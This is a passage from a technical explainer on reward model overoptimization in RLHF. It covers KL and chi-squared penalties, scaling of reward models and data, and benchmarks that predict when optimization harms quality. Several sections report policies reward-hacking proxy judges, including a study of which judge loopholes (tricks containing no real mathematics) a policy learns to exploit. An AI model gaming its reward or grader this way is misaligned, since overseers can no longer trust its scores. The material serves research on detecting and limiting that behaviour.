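Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true quality. If the proxy is true quality V plus an error X, the exact optimum multiplies each answer's probability by

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

Because V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. Average true quality is the same as if the policy had optimized V alone, and it keeps rising as β shrinks.

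The reward models that Kwa and colleagues checked appear to have light tails, yet gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments probably depended on true quality, although the OpenAI reward models used there may instead have had heavier tails.

They show how much dependence between error and quality matters with an example in which true quality, V, has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It averages zero at every level of quality, but very high proxy scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors. True quality therefore levels off as the required score rises, instead of growing without limit. They give its limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because the better middling answers need smaller errors to reach the required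 score.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that reward hacking can occur without heavy tails. Their judge's scores cannot exceed 9, which rules out the mechanism in the table, yet the policies hacked the judge at every penalty weight. To check for heavy tails, an experimenter can take the scored answers from a best-of-n pool and plot the share above each score, with the share on a logarithmic scale. A curve that flattens towards the right suggests a heavy tail, while one that falls in a straight line or increasingly steeply suggests a light tail, though the proxy's errors may still be harmful.

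### Penalizing rare answers more heavily

Changing the type of penalty might help where changing its strength does not. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] − 1,

averaged over the new policy's answers. If an answer becomes 1,000 times more likely, it adds log 1,000, or 6.9, to the average that makes up the KL divergence, but 1,000 to the average in the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages a policy much more strongly from favouring answers that the reference policy rarely gave.

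The proposal rests on a guarantee. If the proxy and true reward have correlation ρ over the reference policy's answers, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

with each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.88, and the policies from the first section give these figures.

| λ | KL divergence (nats) | χ² divergence | Lowest change in quality the guarantee allows | Actual change in quality |
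|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.78 | +0.52 | +0.73 |
| 200 | 2.30 | 23.0 | −1.29 | −1.20 |
| limit | 3.91 | 49.0 | −2.39 | −2.19 |

Between λ = 20 and λ = 200, KL divergence grows about fivefold and chi-squared divergence about thirtyfold, mostly because of the rare bad answer. A chi-squared penalty changes each answer's probability in proportion to its score instead of exponentially, and it also gives better answers here. Mean quality peaks at 0.878, compared with 0.862 for a KL penalty. The 0.878 peak is at a KL divergence of 0.67 nats, where the KL-penalized policy has a mean quality of 0.857. So a different penalty can, at least in principle, improve quality at a given KL divergence.

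The guarantee is of little use for policies that have moved far from the reference policy. Chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats. At that distance, even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy reward would have to rise by about 65 standard deviations for the guarantee to imply any improvement, and the largest possible rise is about 4.5 if proxy rewards are normally distributed. With the same correlation, the guarantee stops being useful at about 4 nats.

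Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in reinforcement learning with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The table gives the median gold reward over five seeds at each penalty's best coefficient.

| Training | Gold reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
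| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented a large fall. The difference between them is 0.13, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, which is weak evidence that chi-squared gives better answers. Chi-squared's smaller spread across seeds is more encouraging, though five seeds are too few to estimate it well. The unpenalized baseline had already collapsed, so the comparison doesn't show whether stopping that run early would have worked as well as either penalty.

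The proxy's training data and the gold model also came from different sources, so part of the fall may reflect differences between two sets of preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack the gold model too with enough optimization, so they chose not to train a policy on it for comparison.

For systems that take many steps, the penalty may also need to cover the states a policy reaches. In a simulator of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's actions while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. In this simulator, penalizing changes in the states reached improved on the reference policy, while penalizing changes in actions did not. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, the two penalties are equivalent.

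### What a practitioner can infer from a tuned penalty

The coefficient with the highest gold reward gives a good KL distance for that proxy, policy and training setup, but tuning it doesn't make the proxy more reliable. A new reward model may have a different score scale and a different best distance, so reusing the old coefficient without new gold measurements would be a guess.

A policy with a low KL divergence can also be overoptimized. The best distance was only 0.6 nats in the three-answer example, while the two final Reddit summarizers had moved 14 and 18 nats. Without gold measurements, a practitioner can't tell which side of the peak a policy is on.

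With those measurements, choosing a checkpoint often takes less compute than choosing a coefficient. One unpenalized run passes through a range of distances, whereas testing five coefficients with three seeds each takes fifteen runs. A penalty still helps when training has to continue for a fixed time or when gold measurements are infrequent, because a penalized policy can settle near a good distance instead of passing it between two measurements.

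## Varying the reward model's size and training data

A KL penalty can stop a policy from moving so far that its answers get much worse, but it doesn't fix the reward model's flaws. Developers can try to fix some of those flaws by training a larger reward model or collecting more preference comparisons. Experiments can measure how much either change improves the policy's answers and how much further the policy can move before they get worse.

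### Designing the sweep

The experimenter trains a series of proxy reward models that differ in one respect, such as their number of parameters, and applies the same optimization to each. The reference policy, prompts, preference labels and order of the training data stay the same. When the amount of data varies, each dataset should contain all of the next smaller one, so that each step only adds comparisons.

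The learning rate may need to change with the proxy's size, because a rate that suits a small proxy can make a large one perform worse. Aouad's team tested two rates in pilot runs with 75,000 comparisons and kept the one with the lower loss on held-out comparisons. An experimenter can repeat that test at each proxy size.

With best-of-n, every proxy can rank the same pool of answers, so any difference between two gold reward curves comes from the proxies and not from random variation in the sampled answers.

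Three numbers summarize each curve: the height of the peak, the distance d at which it occurs, and how fast gold reward falls afterwards. In the best-of-n formula, R = d(α − βd), moving x units of d past the peak lowers gold reward by βx². The table uses invented coefficients to show how raising α differs from lowering β.

| Proxy | α | β | Gold gain at n = 64 | Peak gold gain | KL at the peak (nats) | Loss one unit of d past the peak |
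|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 0.20 |
| Higher α | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 9.0 | 0.20 |
| Lower β | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.46 | 2.50 | 25 | 0.10 |

The two improved proxies look equally good at n = 64, so an experimenter who measured only there would miss that the one with the lower β can withstand far more optimization.

### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. Larger proxies led to higher gold reward and a later peak. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so the team held it constant and let only β vary. These trends are regular enough that an experimenter can train a few small proxies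 and predict the peak gold reward for sizes within or somewhat beyond their range.

Extrapolating much further is risky. In the reinforcement learning formula, each equal drop in β moves the peak farther than the last. In the earlier example, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 doubled the peak's distance to 41 nats, and lowering it again to 0.30 would move the peak to 106 nats. If β kept falling linearly with the logarithm of reward model size, it would also reach zero at some finite size, and the formula would then predict that gold reward never falls.

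The gold model was a bigger network of the same design as the proxies, so the largest proxies were also the most similar to it. They may have done better partly because they made the same mistakes. A larger reward model does not come to resemble human raters in this way, so its advantage in real RLHF could be smaller. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the gold judge came from a different model family, larger non-reasoning judges still delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

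In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested LLM judges with up to 14 billion parameters on short-story writing, a task with no right answers. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained it on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 22,000 more pairs, and trained Qwen3 proxies of five sizes on those pairs.

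The policies were trained with online DPO. At each step, the policy generates two new stories for a prompt, the proxy picks the better one, and the policy is trained on that choice with the DPO loss from the previous section. Because the stories always come from the current policy, the proxy has to judge text increasingly unlike the Reddit stories it was trained on.

The team measured quality by having the gold judge compare stories from different stages of training, then converting its verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. These are the highest ratings that a 4-billion-parameter policy reached with some of the judges. "Answer-only" judges give just a verdict, while "thinking" judges write out their reasoning first.

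| Proxy judge | Highest gold rating | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 4B | 1,488 | 420 |
| Answer-only, 8B | 1,549 | 460 |
| Answer-only, 14B | 1,719 | 430 |
| Thinking, 8B | 1,507 | 460 |
| Thinking, 14B | 1,451 | 440 |

Stories kept improving as answer-only judges grew to more than three times the policy's size. The pattern was less regular with thinking judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outdid the 14-billion one. A straight-line fit across the study's 16 matched runs gives a gain of about 136 points for each doubling in the size of an answer-only judge and 116 for a thinking judge. A 136-point lead means winning 69% of comparisons. The fit explains 95% of the variation, but it uses six coefficients for 16 runs, with one run per setting, and Raychev and colleagues offer it as a description, not a prediction.

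Most of the runs lasted about 460 steps, so several of these ratings may be lower than the true peaks. A separate sweep of β in the DPO loss, with an answer-only judge, also suggests this. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, raised the highest gold rating from 357 to 1,122. If the policies had already passed their peak, moving further should have lowered their ratings.

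One run did show clear overoptimization. A 4-billion-parameter policy was trained against a thinking judge of the same size. Its gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 502 at step 460, while its rating by the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. (These ratings come from a separate tournament and cannot be compared with those in the table.) The 301-point fall means the gold judge would prefer the earlier stories about 85% of the time. The ratings are noisy, and the policy's gold rating was still 577 at step 450, but the overall fall is about four times the 75-point drop over the last ten steps.

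A judge's training mattered about as much as its size. At every size, thinking judges agreed with the gold judge on held-out Reddit stories more often than answer-only judges did. Yet answer-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, by an average of 126 points across all eight. Longer training could also make a thinking judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the later checkpoint produced a worse policy. Experiments that vary judge size therefore need to hold the judge's format, training method and training length fixed.

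The gold judge may have biased these results, because it is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and may score stories much as the answer-only proxies do. A much larger Qwen3 judge compared the best stories from the two kinds of policy and chose the answer-only policies' stories in 42 of 80 pairs, which is no clear advantage. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories opened with the same line when its gold rating peaked. Stories can evidently get a higher gold rating even if many readers would find them repetitive, and nobody has checked whether readers would notice the gains from a larger judge.

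### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy reward model. They used a 12-million-parameter proxy in the reinforcement learning experiments and tested every combination of model size and data for best-of-n. More data raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β varied less regularly with data than with model size.

Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Their held-out loss stayed close to log 2, or 0.693, the loss of a model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, and optimizing against them barely raised the gold reward. Larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as small ones to start learning, although the team warns that other OpenAI experiments had suggested otherwise. Above that threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and larger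 ones generally improved faster.

A small dataset also means fewer training steps, so the team checked whether the proxies simply needed longer training. They compared one pass through the data with four passes, and with one pass through four times as much data.

| Training data | Held-out loss | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
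| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The last two rows involve the same amount of training, but repeating the data did not change gold reward at all, while new comparisons improved it substantially. The proxies had too little information, at least between 2,000 and 8,000 comparisons, a range the team chose to straddle the threshold. A proxy with much more data might respond differently to repetition.

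A larger reward model and more training data both reduce held-out loss. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether size or data had reduced the loss, but they describe their evidence as weak. The evidence comes from gold reward at a single level of optimization pressure, n = 1,000, so it does not show whether the two proxies' curves peak at the same distance or fall equally fast.

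### How peak gold reward grows with data

Aouad and colleagues looked for a formula linking the amount of data to the best achievable gold reward. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on ten dataset sizes, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and measured the highest average gold gain that each proxy allowed. They then fitted

peak gain = a + b · f(M),

where M is the number of comparisons and f is one of four functions. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each fit explains, for four of their ten settings.

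| Proxy | Labels | Optimization | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Hard | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Random | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Random | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Hard | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, since ten times as much data does not bring even three times the gain. The choice between √(log M), which the team favours, and log M is much less certain. For the smallest proxy, the two fit equally well, except that log M fits slightly better when the labels are random. For the two larger proxies with hard labels, √(log M) fits significantly better. The R² range of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract covers only hard labels. With random labels, which imitate human noise, R² was between 94.7%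 and 96.3%.

Curves in log M and √(log M) should fit almost equally well over this range. If they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. Even at 3 million comparisons, the further increase would be 30% of that rise under √(log M) and 37% under log M, a difference that hardly matters when budgeting for labels.

The design also makes it harder to say what caused the growth, because the team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs of answers. The smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers a thousand, so some of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of pairs. Consistent with this, a study summarized on the DAIR.AI page *Reinforcement Learning* found that more varied training data helps a reward model more than additional answers to the same prompts. An experimenter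 could separate the two effects by training one proxy on 300 pairs for each of 10 prompts and another on 3 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts.

The number of training steps also grew with the size of the dataset. Each update used 600 comparisons and the proxies made one pass through the data, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. A control with repeated passes, like the one Gao's team ran, would show how much of the early growth came from longer training.

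The cutoff at n = 8,192 could also have affected the curve's shape. Proxies trained on the most data are the most likely to have peaked beyond the cutoff, which would flatten the right-hand end of the curve and make slow growth look even slower.

### Why more data brings diminishing returns

The favoured formula comes from a theoretical model in which a policy chooses from a long list of possible answers. Each answer has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p. The experimenter picks the M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy with a KL divergence of at most K can then gain more than

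σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The part with K is the limit on gold reward derived earlier from KL divergence alone. The other part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy knows nothing about the rest, so choosing one of the rest gains nothing on average. For a given prompt, an average of at most 2pM of the compared answers are suitable. The policy can do no better than choose the best of these. Let Z be that answer's gain, or zero if all of them are below average. For any positive t,

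exp(t · E[Z]) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The second replaces the largest term with the sum of all of them. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The logarithm appears because the best of a set of normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above it.

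The team also shows that a policy can get reasonably close to this limit. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers uses up the M comparisons and ranks all the answers. The policy then draws about e^K of the suitable ones at random and returns the highest-ranked. This is best-of-n with a perfect ranking, and for large K and p√(2M) its gain is about σ√(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M)))). With random labels, ranking the answers by their share of wins gives the same growth but needs more comparisons to average out the noise.

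The assumption of independent rewards is strong, because it means that comparing two answers gives the policy no information about any third answer, whereas a real reward model learns general features of good writing or correct code. The experiment relied on such general features, since the test prompts and their answers were new to the proxies. Taken literally, the theory would predict no gain on them. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylized measure of how well the data carries over from one prompt to another. The close fits are therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for this explanation of it.

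### Setting the KL budget

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further no longer raises the limit. The team concludes that developers should increase the KL budget in line with log(pM). The figures below assume p = 0.001, an invented value.

| Comparisons | KL beyond which the limit stops rising (nats) | Highest possible gain (in units of σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 4,800 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
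| 38,400 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 300,000 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so the rule is more useful for adjusting an existing budget than for choosing a first one. When 2pM is large, ten times as much data raises the budget by log 10, or 2.3 nats. In the construction that ranks every pair, the useful distance grows only half as fast, by about 1.2 nats. So an experimenter who found the best distance to be 6 nats with 30,000 comparisons might look between about 7.2 and 8.3 nats with 300,000.

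This advice is untested for trained policies, which need a much larger KL divergence to achieve the same gain. A developer would need to measure the best KL divergence in actual training at both dataset sizes before relying on the advice.

The theory also does not predict a decline in gold reward, because the proxy in the proof is a posterior mean, which is an answer's expected gold reward given the comparison data. A policy's expected gold reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so raising one always raises the other. If the comparisons provide little information about an answer, its posterior mean stays near the overall average, and a strange answer cannot get a high score by luck. Ordinary reward model training does not prevent this, since a network can give an extreme score to an answer unlike anything in its data. The formula can suggest where further optimization stops helping,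 but experiments are needed to find where it starts to reduce gold reward.

### The size of the policy

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy finds a reward model's flaws sooner by optimizing policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. The larger policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps, so it had not simply learned faster.

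The team suggests, as one explanation, that RLHF resembles Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In this view, a larger reference policy models the human demonstrations it learned from more accurately than a smaller one, but the same reward shifts both in the same way. The team calls this only a possible hypothesis, and two policy sizes are too few to reveal a trend. The study that *Reinforcement Learning* summarizes also found that larger policies benefit less from a fixed reward model.

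The results of the newer story-writing experiment are less reassuring. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130. The largest policy reached the highest peak but began to decline first. With an answer-only judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy did not peak until step 450, late in training.

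These results may not contradict the earlier ones, because they give the peak in training steps, while Gao and colleagues give it in nats of KL divergence. If the larger policy moved further with each step, all the policies could have peaked at the same KL divergence. The saved KL values cannot show whether this happened, because some were smoothed and it is not fully known how the others were processed. Anyone repeating the comparison should record the KL divergence of each saved policy and train several seeds at each size.

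The same runs help compare adding parameters to the policy with adding them to the judge. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached a rating of 1,645, compared with 1,513 when the sizes were swapped. With thinking judges, the larger policy and smaller judge did worse, at 1,402 compared with 1,488. Each figure is the average of a run's five best ratings. There was only one run per setup, but the reversal suggests that a developer should test the split again after changing the type of judge.

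## Predicting from tests before training how a reward model will hold up

Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of computing, so developers would like to reject the bad ones first. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a full training run as the gold standard but prohibitively expensive, and try to predict its result from tests that don't require training a policy. In these tests, the reward model scores a fixed set of answers of known quality.

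### Pairwise accuracy

Most benchmarks report pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. RewardBench has 2,977 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, according to *RightDiff* (2026). Guessing would get half right. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes two harder benchmarks. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers. RM-Bench varies the length, formatting and style of good and bad answers to check whether the reward model still prefers the good ones.

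A reward model can have high test accuracy and still fail under optimization because of the errors that remain. In the three-answer example, the proxy ordered about 92% of pairs correctly, yet best-of-n with a hundred samples gave worse answers than the reference policy. Reinforcement learning can also produce answers that no test set drawn from the reference policy would contain. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) makes a similar objection to comparing mean proxy and gold rewards, because a mean can hide disagreements among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most for optimization.

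### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether pairwise accuracy predicts how a reward model will hold up under optimization. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 proxy-gold pairs. The team then optimized the same Llama model against each reward model, using best-of-n with n = 1,280 and PPO without a KL penalty.

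To score a proxy, they divided the gold gain from optimizing the proxy by the gold gain from optimizing the gold model directly. A score of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the gold model. (They present this ratio as a measure of regret, although higher is better.)

The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this score was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems harsh for best-of-n, but proxies with similar accuracy did often lead to quite different policies. The PPO figure is also unstable, since an appendix gives 0.48 for what appears to be the same setting.

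Accuracy alone cannot predict how well a reward model will hold up, because it is the same whichever of two models is the gold model. If A orders 80% of pairs the same way as B, then B orders 80% of pairs the same way as A. The policy outcomes, however, depended on which model was gold. When the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels, gold reward hardly fell under best-of-n. When it was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward fell noticeably with nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy.

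If a proxy differed from the gold reward only by independent normal noise, as in the simple model from earlier, accuracy would be enough. For a proxy with accuracy a,

gold gain per point of proxy gain = cos²(πa).

Wen and colleagues numerically compute how the gold reward gained per point of proxy reward depends on accuracy, but the exact form follows from a standard result. Two normal variables with zero mean and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. When the variables are the differences in gold and proxy score between two answers, this probability is the accuracy, and the gain per point is ρ². An accuracy of 60% therefore gives a gain of 0.10, 75% gives 0.50, and 90% gives 0.90. The formula is never negative, so it cannot predict a fall in gold reward, and some of the measured results were far from its predictions.

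The choice of test set also changed the correlations:

- Taking the test answers from the policy about to be optimized did not reliably help. The correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for RewardBench's own answers.
- The quality of the answers mattered more. The most informative pairs for PPO set a top-ranked answer against a middling one, while for best-of-n they set a middling answer against a poor one. This fits with PPO moving the policy further towards high-scoring answers.
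- Accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted best-of-n results in mathematics far better than accuracy on other prompts did. For PPO it predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.145.
- Five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, by 0.02 to 0.03.

The ten reward models differed only in label noise. In a further best-of-n test, accuracy was a much poorer predictor of how well reward models held up when they had been trained on different amounts of data. The public reward models a developer might choose between vary at least that much.

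### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. A reward model that scores a good answer 0.501, an average one 0.500 and a bad one 0.499 has perfect accuracy but gives the policy very little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this separation by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt.

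The reason is easiest to see in a simplified policy that has one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer, which a softmax turns into a probability. Raising the logit of answer y changes the mean reward at the rate

π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − mean reward].

If every likely answer scores close to the mean, all these rates are close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues prove that for language models more generally, the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

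To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth reward kept the gold model's ranking but moved its scores closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

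| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
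| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark built from UltraFeedback answers would rank the five proxy reward models almost in reverse order of their accuracy on the policy's own answers. Proxies with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's answers were poor training signals for the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

The squeezed reward raised gold reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy worked better than training on the gold model itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is weak evidence against accuracy, because there were only seven rewards and the two perfectly accurate ones had the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues say that accuracy is generally desirable.

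Reward variance predicts how fast a policy will learn, not how far it can go before gold reward falls. In longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner for policies trained on the proxies than for those trained on the gold model, and could decline. In an experiment with a fixed number of steps, a reward model with low variance may look robust only because the policy has barely moved. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence would show how little it has moved.

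A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, so gold reward did not rise as much. Which reward model was best also depended on the policy, which is a problem for any benchmark that publishes a single ranking. The variance of a reward model makes no difference to best-of-n sampling.

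### Designing a benchmark to track overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, started from the outcome and looked for a cheap test that would predict it. They ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 on the MATH-500 problems with 14 public reward models. For each one they fitted the best-of-n formula to the proxy and gold scores and calculated

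γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold curve.

Measuring γ requires scoring over 500,000 answers per reward model. The team compared it with 16 tests that need less computation, all using the same 500 problems. For five of these tests, the table shows r², the share of the variation in γ that the test explains. In these results, the gold reward is whether the final answer is correct, and the policy is a Mistral model.

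| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | To pass | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person (as in RewardBench) | One, from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF | Correct answer scores higher | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | Correct answer scores higher | 0.82 |
| Three styles of one answer (as in RM-Bench) | Three styles of one answer | Average over the nine pairs | 0.41 |
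| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | Average over the nine pairs | 0.89 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | Every correct answer beats every incorrect one | 0.94 |

The first test fails because its two kinds of answer differ in more than correctness. The human solutions average 219 tokens and skip steps, while the GPT-4 answers are much wordier, so a reward model can tell them apart by length. Answers from many models make a better test than restyled copies of one answer. A reward model fails the strictest test if it gives even one wrong answer a high score, which makes the test resemble best-of-n. Random scores would pass it one time in twenty.

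But γ measures only the gap between proxy and gold reward. If the proxy gain were exactly twice the gold gain at every distance, γ would be 1 and the policy would keep improving. A benchmark that tracks γ may therefore be good for predicting which reward models lead to better answers, but not which ones will make a policy worse.

Kim and colleagues also warn against choosing the benchmark that tracks γ most closely. One test had an r² near 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO results, while another test exceeded 0.83 for PPO results. They see this as another case of Goodhart's law, but chance could also explain it, since they ran PPO with at most ten reward models per policy.

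A more direct test is a small best-of-n experiment on existing answers that have already been marked. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, by Frick and colleagues, uses a benchmark with 32 answers of known correctness to each of 2,555 prompts. It plots how often the answer that the reward model scores highest among K is correct, for K from 1 to 32. On one set of coding problems, many reward models showed overoptimization within this range, with correctness falling as K grew. Such a fall is a strong reason to reject a reward model for similar tasks, but a rising curve is weaker evidence that the model will hold up in training, because best-of-32 has a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats from the initial policy.

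### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

An LLM judge may have a dozen known flaws, and a policy may exploit only one of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one. Their judges graded a policy's answers to mathematics problems by comparing them with the known solutions. The study covered 14 flaws, each of which leads some judges to accept as correct a kind of answer that contains no real mathematics.

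For a policy to learn such a trick, it has to produce it and the judge has to reward it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate each flaw's exposure, the number of rewarded attempts expected in one training step:

exposure = answers per step × policy's rate of producing it × judge's rate of accepting it.

The researchers sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy to measure how often it produced each trick, and tried each trick on 471 problems to measure how often the judge accepted it. In one run, the policy produced trick A in 2.13% of answers and trick B in 0.59%, and the judge accepted A 61% of the time and B 90% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the exposure, or expected number of accepted uses per step, was about 3.3 for A and 1.4 for B. The policy exploited A first, even though the judge accepted B at a higher rate.

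The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy, using GRPO for 300 steps without a KL penalty. The model almost never produced these tricks on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the team added controlled amounts of them to its earlier fine-tuning data. The main experiment had 24 core runs with four judges, 9 held-out runs with three other judges, and 3 control runs without added tricks. The team recorded all the exposure scores before training.

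| | Runs with exploitation | Highest exposure named the first flaw exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Core runs | 7 of 24 | 7 of 7 |
| Held-out runs | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Later runs with one trick blocked by a rule | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Later runs with only two tricks added | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit in only 6 of the 12 main runs with exploitation, and the policy's production rate alone did so in only 2. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 led to exploitation in the core runs. Used as a threshold, that figure correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in 8 of the 9 held-out runs.

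A judge's accuracy on the policy's normal answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge scored 97.9% on those answers, and the model it was built from scored 93.3%. With hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

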